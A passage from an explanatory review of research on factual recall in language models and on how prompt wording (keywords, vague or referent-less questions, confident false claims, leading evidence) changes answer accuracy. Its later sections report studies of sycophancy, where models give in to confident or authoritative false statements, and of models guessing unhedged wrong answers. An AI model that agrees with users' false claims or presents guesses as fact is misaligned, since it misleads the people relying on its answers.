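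The passage tests can also give the wrong result about whether a model stored a fact. A passage of about a hundred words gives far more hints than a short question, so a model might guess a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to avoid guessable answers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The tests can also miss a stored fact if the model learned it from some other text and the Wikipedia passage doesn't prompt the model to produce it.

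The WikiProfile percentages also don't apply to facts in general. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training, and a page's introduction tends to contain its better-known facts. GPT-4.1 encoded 96 percent of the facts in WikiProfile and knew 66 percent without thinking, but it answered only 38 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Many of its errors on SimpleQA may well involve facts it hadn't encoded.

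### Facts learned in one direction

The reverse questions come from *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about people, such as the composer of a made-up work called *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could name the person from it 96.7 percent of the time. When the name came first, the model never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

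The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 percent of 1,000 celebrities, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the pairs were drawn from the parent questions GPT-4 had answered correctly.

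The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training changes the weights. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A without making A more probable after B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens of text don't solve this, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They also trained models on reversed text, with names left intact, and performance on reverse questions improved greatly.

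Calderon and colleagues measured a much smaller gap between direct and reverse questions than the one for invented facts. GPT-5 answered direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded and reverse questions for 74 percent. One would expect this if training text states many real facts several times and in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues used the multiple-choice versions to test whether the remaining gap is caused by a failure to store facts. A model that had never stored a connection between Oasis and the Boardwalk would have little more than a one-in-four chance of picking Oasis from four bands. A model that had stored the connection but couldn't recall it should do much better, because it only has to recognise the answer. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for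 the other four.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The result is stronger evidence that the models store the fact than that they store it in both directions, because once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can use the connection it learned, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without needing the reverse one. Either way, the weights contain the fact, but the model doesn't produce it when asked the open question.

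*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split in a model that was trained further on a specialist subject. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent, but its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This is weaker evidence, because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

### Rare facts and improbable answers

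Models make more errors about obscure subjects, and earlier research usually attributed this to a lack of capacity to store the facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it encoded but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. So for the strongest models, rarity mainly affects recall, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, rarity still affects storage a great deal.

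Recall often fails at the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, much as hearing the first sound of a word can help a person recall it. For the Boardwalk question, the cue might be the "O" of "Oasis". They tested 16 downloadable models with up to 72 billion weights and excluded one-token answers. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40 to 50 percent, and it did not shrink as models got larger.

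A cue also gives away information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct starts with incorrect ones of the same type, such as "L" for London, to which the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The preference is real but modest, so some of the corrected answers were probably informed guesses.

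Some stored answers are so improbable that a model practically never produces them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge by how often a correct answer to a question scored higher than an incorrect one. One set of scores came from the model's output, including its response when asked whether an answer was true. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe ranked answers better than any output-based score, by 40 percent on average. The researchers call this difference hidden knowledge. It ranged from 14 percent for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2.

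When Gemma 2 was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which probably explains the mistake. The model never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. On 9 percent of about 1,700 questions, the probe likewise ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced a correct answer.

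The probe was trained on other questions with known answers, so it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer as well as the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, such as the original Wikipedia passage, a model may produce a fact that seems to exist only in its hidden states.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

Thinking before answering improved recall even on questions that take no reasoning, such as naming the venue of Oasis's first gig. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

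Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking only makes answers more varied. It does more than that in models trained to think, which became more consistently correct. Variety alone might lead a model that names the wrong venue eight times out of eight to name the Boardwalk twice, but it can't produce consistency. The Gemma 3 models weren't trained to think and were only told to reason step by step. They got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so variety may be most of the effect for them.

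Thinking might also let a model infer an answer that it never stored. For example, it could reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club and that new bands played there. If this were the main effect, thinking should also help with facts that the model didn't encode. By thinking, the models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts that they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues therefore think that thinking mainly helps recall, but they admit that inference could produce some of the same pattern, because a model that lacks one fact about a band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

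In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking could help recall, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They found that questions labelled as complex gained no more from thinking than simple ones. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with this filler. Using the sentence only once helped less. The filler contains no information, so the gain must come from the additional computation the network performs as it processes more tokens. The benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

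The content of the thinking also matters. Asked "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers turned thinking off and put the list in the prompt, without the statement that gave away the answer, the model still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Related facts seem to make the model more likely to produce the missing one, an effect the researchers call factual priming.

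They attribute most of the benefit of thinking to these facts, judging by whether any of up to 100 attempts was correct. For someone who asks once, the extra computation may matter more. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified, slightly more than filler, which scored 26.2 percent.

A model can also invent facts while it is thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4 percent of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly when all the facts in its thinking were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference. But even on the same question, thinking that contained a false fact was less likely to end in a correct answer.

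Training can improve recall without adding facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve this reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model reliably recall answers it had rarely gotten right. The method needs an occasional correct answer to reward, so it would work poorly for an answer like "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

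### Does phrasing affect recall or not?

Calderon and colleagues report that phrasing does not affect recall. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded closely to Wikipedia with naturally worded ones. The tests covered all 13 models with and without thinking, direct and reverse questions, and the multiple-choice versions. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues, who found that rewording changed many individual answers.

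Both findings can be true because they come from different measurements. Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distribution of right and wrong answers under each wording, so gains on some facts can cancel losses on others, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. If a model got 150 of the 2,150 facts right only in the Wikipedia wording and another 150 only in the natural wording, both wordings would get the same score. Comparing the scores would show no effect, even though the wording decided the result for 300 facts, or 14 percent.

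The tests could also miss a small change in the score itself. If they treat the two wordings as separate samples, and accuracy is around 80 percent, a single difference would have to reach almost 5 percentage points to be significant after the correction. Most of the changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues measured were smaller than that.

Faghih and colleagues also graded a single answer to each wording. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight, so one unlucky answer rarely changed the result. However, they count a model as knowing a fact only if its result is correct in both wordings. A model that names Oasis in one wording and another band in the other does not meet that standard, so some of the recall failures they report are cases of prompt sensitivity.

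## Do search-like terms get better answers than ordinary questions?

Search-like terms are prompts made of names and keywords, such as "ieee rosenblatt award 2010" to find out who won the Rosenblatt award. They probably get better answers than a vague question, because they identify what the user is asking about. But there is no good evidence that they beat a full question containing the same names, and some evidence that they do worse.

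### What people type

Even before chat assistants, people with a specific question in mind often typed only keywords or part of a sentence into search engines. *Translating Web Search Queries into Natural Language Questions* (Kumar, Dandapat and Chordia, 2020) describes a system built at Microsoft to turn such queries back into questions.

Many people type keywords even when a language model will write the answer. The Danish National Encyclopedia has a system that searches about 240,000 articles and generates an answer from what it finds. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, analysed 1,000 real queries from its logs. The median length was 5.5 words, and nearly 9 percent of the queries were a single word. A typical query was "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). They classed 40.4 percent as keyword-style and only 21.0 percent as well-formed sentences, so at least 38.6 percent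 were neither. Three in ten queries had a question mark.

People write more when they have a problem to explain. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) examined 3,847 legal questions that members of the public put to GPT-4 in 2023 through the Czech legal group Frank Bold. The median question was 117 characters long, or perhaps 15 to 20 words. The longest ran to 8,499 characters, since some people pasted in documents and email histories, while the shortest were single words such as "rent" and "divorce". About 30 percent of the queries gave facts about the user's own situation, and 65 percent sought information about the law rather than advice on what to do. Both percentages are rough because GPT-4o sorted the queries and nobody checked the results.

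Much of the difference between the two logs comes from the task, since an encyclopedia user can name a topic but a tenant in a dispute has to describe the situation. The Czech system also allowed no follow-up questions, which gave people a reason to include everything at once. A few very long Czech queries pull the mean length up to 224 characters, almost twice the median, so reporting only the mean makes long queries look more typical than they are.

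The design of the input box also affects what people type. In *Starting Conversations with Search Engines* (2023), participants described a laptop they wanted to buy. With one design, 43 percent of the queries were complete sentences, while people using a keyword search box typed mostly fragments such as "windows laptop 8gb RAM". Fuller sentences tended to contain more of the key facts, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

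Neither log comes from a general chat assistant such as ChatGPT, where the share of keyword prompts could be quite different. Most benchmarks, including SimpleQA, use complete questions, so their scores are a poor guide to how well models handle keywords.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

We found no experiment that compares how often a model answers correctly when asked for the same facts in keywords and in full questions, without web search. The closest is the part of the Danish study that used artificial queries. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,000 queries based on encyclopedia articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each as a keyword phrase and as a natural question. One pair, translated from Danish, was "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" and "What distinguishes impressionism from earlier European painting traditions?"

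A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether the retrieved articles supported it and whether it addressed the query. If the search found nothing, the system declined to answer and scored 1. When the search matched queries to articles by meaning, questions averaged about 3.9 and keywords about 3.0 (calculated from the differences that Hussain and Nielbo report). Most of the gap arose because the search found nothing for many more of the keyword phrases. When a language model first wrote a hypothetical answer and the system looked for articles resembling it, keywords and questions both scored 4.61.

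The keywords therefore mainly made it harder to find the right article, and a better search method removed the disadvantage. The comparison is not quite fair to keywords, because the rewriting lost content as well as grammar; the impressionism phrase, for example, no longer mentions a comparison with earlier painting. The judge scored answers on relevance and support, not on whether they matched a known fact.

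Full questions can also work better than keywords in document search. *AgAsk* (2022), which describes a system that answers farmers' questions from scientific documents, reports that full questions produced better rankings in most cases, especially with neural ranking models. Older research had found that wordy queries did worse.

The evidence for closed-book answers is indirect. Compared with a vague question, a search-like prompt usually names the particular person, thing or event it is about. It also tends to use distinctive vocabulary, and it omits the words that specify what the user wants to know. These changes can have different effects, and most studies are relevant to only one or two of them.

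### Vague questions and wrong answers

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features of questions that are associated with fabrication. Their 369,837 questions come from 13 benchmarks rather than from logs, although they call them real-world queries. GPT-4o labelled each question for 17 features, such as whether it was specific or contained rare words. The same model then wrote six close paraphrases of each question and answered them. A question counted as safe if all six answers were acceptable, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. This measure counts any wrong answer as a fabrication.

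The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of a worse category with and without each feature, holding the other features constant. If 30 percent of specific questions were risky, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 50 percent of otherwise similar vague questions were risky. The last column uses a stricter comparison that also controls for the benchmark each question came from.

| Feature | Example or meaning | Odds ratio | Change in share of risky questions |
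|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Unclear "he", "it" or "that" | "Is he the same person who founded the company?" | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Rare words | "syzygy" | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
| Named entities | Names of people, places or products | 1.01 | 0 |
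| Domain specificity | Specialist terminology | 1.00 | 0 to +1 point |
| Clear intention | "Summarize", "compare" | 0.85 | No reliable estimate |
| Answerability | Has a verifiable answer | 0.33 | No reliable estimate |

Containing a name did little to set the safer questions apart, because about 70 percent of the questions contained one. A question can also contain a name and still be vague. "Tell me about Tesla", for example, could refer to the company, its cars or its shares.

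These figures are correlations, because Watson and colleagues did not rewrite vague questions to be more specific and ask them again. Vague questions may also be harder in other ways. For example, SQuAD is one of the largest benchmarks in the study, and people wrote its questions about a passage in front of them, but in one setting GPT-4o had to answer without the passage. A vague question can also have several reasonable answers, but the benchmark accepts only one. A model that correctly answers a different reading is therefore marked wrong, just like a model that invents something.

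Answerability has the strongest association but is the least useful as advice. GPT-4o labelled a question as answerable if it had a verifiable answer that was widely known or in the supplied text, so the label is close to a measure of whether the question was easy. No rewording will make "Will Stock X crash next month?" answerable. About 93 percent of the questions were labelled answerable, and the rest were so different that the researchers did not estimate the feature's effect in the stricter comparison.

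Longer questions were less risky overall (odds ratio 0.81), but risk rose with length among open-ended questions that came without a passage or answer options.

The contradiction probably comes from combining different kinds of test. Watson and colleagues describe length as including any supplied text, and questions that come with a passage are both longer and easier. Only 8 percent of these were risky, compared with 23 percent of multiple-choice questions and 45 percent of open-ended ones. When all three kinds are combined, longer questions look less risky because more of them have the answer in the prompt. Many of the longer open-ended questions come from HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine several facts, so they are probably also harder. Neither result shows that adding or cutting words would help.

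### What happens when the referent is missing

In an experiment reported in *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each that left out who or what it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with Apache still the expected answer. Five downloadable models answered both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Because every question appears in both versions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

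| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

In about a third of cases, the models asked which person or thing the user meant or declined to answer. Otherwise they guessed, and their guesses were wrong more often than their answers to the full questions. Leaving out who or what the question was about mainly reduced the number of correct answers, which fell by nearly half. The total number of wrong answers did not increase.

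The comparison is fairest for the 469 cases in which a model attempted both versions of a question. In 97 of them, the model answered the full question correctly and the stripped one incorrectly, while the reverse happened in 20. The effect varied between models. Stripping the question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 41.7 to 60.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7 to 43.5 percent for Nemotron 3 Super.

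Nobody could reliably answer "Of which tribe was this chief?", so we can't judge a model's knowledge by a lower score on such questions. Other stripped versions still narrowed the answer down considerably, and the averages combine both kinds. Another 14 questions were unanswerable even in full because they used the phrase "Which of the following" without listing the options. With those 14 excluded, the error rate rose from 34.1 to 48.8 percent, a slightly larger increase than with them included.

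A guess does less harm when its wording shows that it is a guess, but 75.3 percent of wrong answers across both versions contained no hedge. Wrong answers contained hedges more often than correct ones, 24.7 percent against 11.1 percent. Hedging was still a weak warning sign, since 64.0 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 percent of unhedged ones.

The models hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to questions stripped of their referent and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to stripped questions identified the assumed referent or indicated that something was missing. A user who asks about "this chief" and gets the name of a tribe usually can't tell which chief the answer is about.

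The share without a hedge may be a little too high, because Sadi and colleagues did not count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges. The two raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed so closely that the mistake was easy to miss. A later review corrected the clarification rate by moving 247 replies out of the correct and incorrect categories.

The test conditions may also have made the models less likely to ask for clarification. Their standing instructions were to answer "accurately and concisely", and thinking was off or at its lowest setting. No commercial models were tested. A current assistant with thinking switched on may well ask more often.

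### Naming and describing

A question can also describe its subject without naming it. Someone who has forgotten the name of the Rosenblatt award might ask about the IEEE prize named after the inventor of the perceptron. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this kind of rewording on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a second version that described the key subjects by a property or event instead of naming them.

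Six models averaged 61.5 percent on the original questions, 56.4 percent on paraphrases, and 54.5 percent on versions that replaced names with descriptions. Reddy and Karmakar report a 7-point drop for the descriptions, but an ordinary paraphrase lowered the average by 5.1 points. The average for descriptions was only about 2 points below the average for paraphrases, with four models scoring lower on descriptions and two scoring higher.

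The test is too small and inconsistent to show whether search-like terms help. With 100 questions, a two-point difference is only two questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 percent on the original questions, barely above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests a problem with how its answers were read. The average for the original questions is 61.5 percent in one table and 66.0 percent in another. Many of the questions, such as those on mathematics, probably have no person or place to name.

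A better reason to expect names to help is that a description makes the model identify the subject before it can recall the fact. Going from a description to a name is harder for a model than going from a name to a description, as with reverse questions. If the user knows the name, including it removes that step.

### Do distinctive words help by themselves?

A rare word helps a search engine because few pages contain it. For a language model, the features that Watson and colleagues measured suggest that unusual words bring no special benefit. (This is about rare words, not rare facts.)

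The exact term can still matter when it identifies something, as "Hierarchy of needs" identified Maslow's theory before Kostić and colleagues replaced it with synonyms in their study. Although "hierarchy" and "needs" are ordinary words, the phrase is useful because people use it for that theory.

*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) gives another sign of how much word choice matters. Chokshi shortened 1,242 prompts with fixed rules, had GPT-4o mini answer both versions, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Prompts that the rules left almost unchanged scored 0.97. Deleting common words such as "the" and "of" shortened the prompts by 30 percent and lowered similarity to 0.86. Replacing longer words with supposedly shorter synonyms saved only 0.2 percent of the text but lowered similarity more, to 0.81.

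Many of the synonyms were bad. "House" became "family", for example, so some of the drop reflects a change in meaning. The result still suggests that someone who rewords a prompt should be more careful with its names and nouns than with its small words, though it doesn't show that a perfect synonym would do harm.

Exact terms matter more when the system searches for documents before it answers. The Danish encyclopedia's users often typed the name of a topic, which a keyword search could match directly to an article.

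### What is lost without the question

People who type search-like terms tend to leave out two kinds of word that are easy to confuse. The first kind, articles and auxiliary verbs such as "the" and "did", usually adds little to a factual question. The second kind, such as "received" in a question about an award, states the relationship the user is asking about.

Chokshi's results suggest that a model can often do without the first kind. On open questions, answers to shortened prompts had a similarity of 0.92 to the original answers. The similarity was 0.86 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and only 0.67 on a test of common sense, where small words help to establish the situation. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct. Chokshi's rules kept all question words, negatives and question marks, so no question was reduced to a string of keywords.

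The grammatical form of a request also seems less important than the relationship it states. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions as statements, commands and other forms for two models that could search Wikipedia. Commands such as "Name the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri" produced the answers closest to those for the original questions. This command has no question word or question mark, but it still makes clear that the user wants the director's child. The study didn't test keyword versions that left out this relationship.

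Spelling errors lowered accuracy the most. On questions that required combining facts, they reduced the accuracy of QwQ-32B, the larger of the two models, from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. But the errors were much worse than ordinary typing mistakes. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer". A single wrong letter in a common word probably matters far less, but a misspelled name could lead the model, or its search, to the wrong thing.

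There is little evidence on the effect of leaving out the relationship between the terms. The Danish keyword phrases got lower scores than the questions, but mostly because the search found fewer articles. Watson and colleagues found slightly less risk when the user's intention was clear, but it was clear in 96 percent of their questions, and they could not separate its effect from other differences. The main argument is that a prompt such as "Michio Sugeno IEEE" doesn't specify which fact the user wants. The model might describe Sugeno's career, list his awards or explain what the IEEE is. A longer, more general answer may include the right fact, but it also contains more statements that could be wrong.

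### From a vague question to a specific one

Suppose someone wants to know who won the 2010 Rosenblatt award and remembers only part of its name. The prompt could develop like this:

| Version | Prompt | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | "Who won that neural networks award in 2010?" | Which award |
| Search-like terms | "ieee rosenblatt award 2010" | What the user wants to know about the award |
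| Specific question | "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" | Nothing |

Adding the award's name is the best-supported change. The vague question could refer to several prizes, and Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that a model will often pick one without saying so. They also cite a 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues made unclear benchmark questions more specific and accuracy rose. The year also matters, because the award has a different winner each year.

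Restoring "who received" has weaker support, but it adds only two words and rules out other readings of the prompt. A model would probably guess here that the user wants the winner, but a prompt such as "rosenblatt award ieee" would give it much less information to guess from. Restoring "the" and "in" probably doesn't change the answer, and using capital letters or a more formal tone probably doesn't change average accuracy.

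More detail in a question is useful if it distinguishes the subject from something similar, such as another organisation's award of the same name. Other details may only change the style of the answer. When Sadi and colleagues added a phrase such as "As a physician, I need to know:" to medical questions, the average answer grew from 188 to about 268 words. Questions worded as if from a patient or researcher also got longer answers than those that gave no identity. The study measured only length, so the longer answers may not have been better.

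A specific question doesn't guarantee a correct answer. SimpleQA's questions are all specific, and GPT-4.1 still missed most of them. The added details also have to be true. Someone who asks why Sugeno won the award in 2012 has the year wrong, and a model may accept the mistake and give reasons for a 2012 win.

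## How do leading questions and demands for brevity change the answer?

The wrong year in the question about Sugeno's award is a false premise, an untrue assumption built into a question. A question can also include the asker's belief ("I'm sure Sugeno won in 2012") or an instruction about form ("answer in one word"). Each of these gives the model more than a request for information, so none is a neutral paraphrase. Neutral paraphrases barely change average accuracy, but leading wording can change it more because it tends to push answers in one direction.

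### How beliefs get into a search

People often put their beliefs into a query without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly using Google but also ChatGPT and other AI tools. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term. A rater who didn't know the hypothesis judged that 9 to 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). When people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, and only 8 percent said they had wanted to confirm a belief.

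A search engine that ranks pages by relevance returns pages with the same slant as the query. To measure how this affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards their beliefs differed on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a laboratory version, 52 percent of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

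In the ChatGPT study, 774 people each read GPT-3.5's answer to one of these phrases, on one of four topics. The answers acknowledged the other side; the one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned of insomnia and nervousness. Readers' beliefs still shifted toward the slant of the prompt, leaving the groups about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. With Google, the gap was 1.39 standard deviations for nuclear energy and 0.29 for crime. Participants did not write the prompts. The study also measured their beliefs rather than the accuracy of the answers, and a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead people too.

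Leung and Urminsky also tried to reduce the effect. Having people do a second search made no difference. Asking them before the search how the opposite term might change their beliefs roughly halved the gap between the groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. In other studies they changed the results people saw instead. In one, 793 people asked one of two chatbots built on ChatGPT about age and mental ability and got a reply of up to about 250 words. One chatbot had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of ageing afterward (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

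Broader results probably work better than prompting users because people can correct for a slant only after noticing it, and one-sided results look good when they match the query. A broader answer supplies the missing side whether or not the user asks for it. Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm is more effective than prompting users, but they didn't compare the two in one experiment, and their advance reminder did help.

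The wording of a search also explains only a small part of why beliefs persist. In the study that followed people from their first belief to their last, the coefficient linking the two beliefs was 0.64, and the slant of the search term accounted for 0.045 of that, or about 7 percent. Leung and Urminsky add that broader results may not help someone who wants a single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

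### Stating a claim with confidence

Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems, measured how a user's confidence affects whether a model corrects a false claim. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models 580 prompts in English, French and Spanish, containing claims such as urban legends, conspiracy theories and fictional diseases. Some prompts sounded unsure ("Could it be true that..."), others confident ("Many people seem to agree that...") or very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer resisted the claim.

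Confident wording significantly lowered debunking accuracy in 10 of the 17 models, by up to 15 percent. The three Claude models, the three Llama models and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant drop, but they may have had a small one. With 227 unsure and 353 confident prompts, the smallest detectable drop is about 5 to 7 points for a model that debunks 80 to 90 percent of claims.

The prompts differed in more than confidence. Most of the unsure ones ask the model to check the claim, for example with "Do you think that's right?" Several of the very confident ones ask nothing, and some appeal to an authority such as an "extremely smart" teacher. Part of the drop may therefore come from the missing question. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the effect to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and suggests that training on people's preferences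 could cause it.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, separated some of these influences. They stated each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", then asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and the researchers excluded facts the model had not already known.

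Across 16 models, the most persuasive ways to word a false statement included commands, formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. The least persuasive included statements with "might", questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" and reports of someone else's belief. Larger Llama and Gemma models were generally harder to persuade, but chat versions of Qwen 3 followed false statements at a high rate at every size. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high, but a model that goes along with a supposition isn't making a mistake, because the user asked it to.

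A phrase like "I believe" can also lead a model to make the opposite error and correct a user who didn't ask for a correction. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten downloadable models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. But when one user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B answered no, because the claim was wrong.

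The size of this problem depended on the phrase. With "I vaguely remember", the models were 50 points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. With "I believe", the gap was 28 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims than on true ones. The five largest models usually did well with "I am 80% confident", but changing "80%" to "100%" lowered their accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

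Nguyen and Salim attribute most of the errors to misplaced fact-checking. On false claims, the models were right 25.1 percent of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning and 75.8 percent when they didn't. For four common phrases, including "I believe" and "I think", reminding the models that the job was "not fact checking" raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, so they could do the task but often checked the facts instead.

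This seems to conflict with Phare, where confident users got fewer corrections. But Phare's users made claims about the world, while Nguyen and Salim's asked about their own beliefs. The effect of a phrase like "I'm certain" on fact-checking therefore depends largely on the question that comes with it.

### Adding evidence to the prompt

In an early study of leading prompts, *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, Koopman and Zuccon (2023) asked ChatGPT 100 health questions, such as whether zinc can help treat the common cold. It got 80 percent right when the prompt contained only the question and 63 percent when the prompt also included evidence for or against the treatment. Accuracy fell to 28 percent when ChatGPT could also answer "unsure", according to CSIRO (2024), the Australian science agency where Koopman works. The other 72 percent of answers were not necessarily false, since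 "unsure" presumably counted as a failure to give the correct answer.

Koopman said that accuracy fell even when the evidence was correct, and suggested that the evidence might add noise. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so we can infer little about current assistants from the percentages.

A model should sometimes rely on the prompt over what it learned in training. For example, a model trained before the 2026 men's football World Cup final has learned that Argentina is the champion, so a user may need to tell it that Spain won. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested which source models follow when the two conflict. They gave 31 downloadable models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and varied only the wording of the question that followed.

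The wording could reverse the result. Qwen3-14B preferred the capital in the prompt every time after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and similar questions about other countries. When the text continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the stored capital 95 percent of the time. Without "Of course", the figure was 71 percent. This is probably because "of course" usually introduces something well known, while a question straight after a statement looks like a reading exercise, where the answer is in the text.

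When the false statement appeared twice, every model in the older Pythia family followed it at least 85 percent of the time. A fluent passage elaborating on it made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the models plain text to complete, without chat formatting, and their largest model had 32 billion weights, so a chat assistant may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any claim about what a model "relies on" based on a single template.

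### When the question assumes something false

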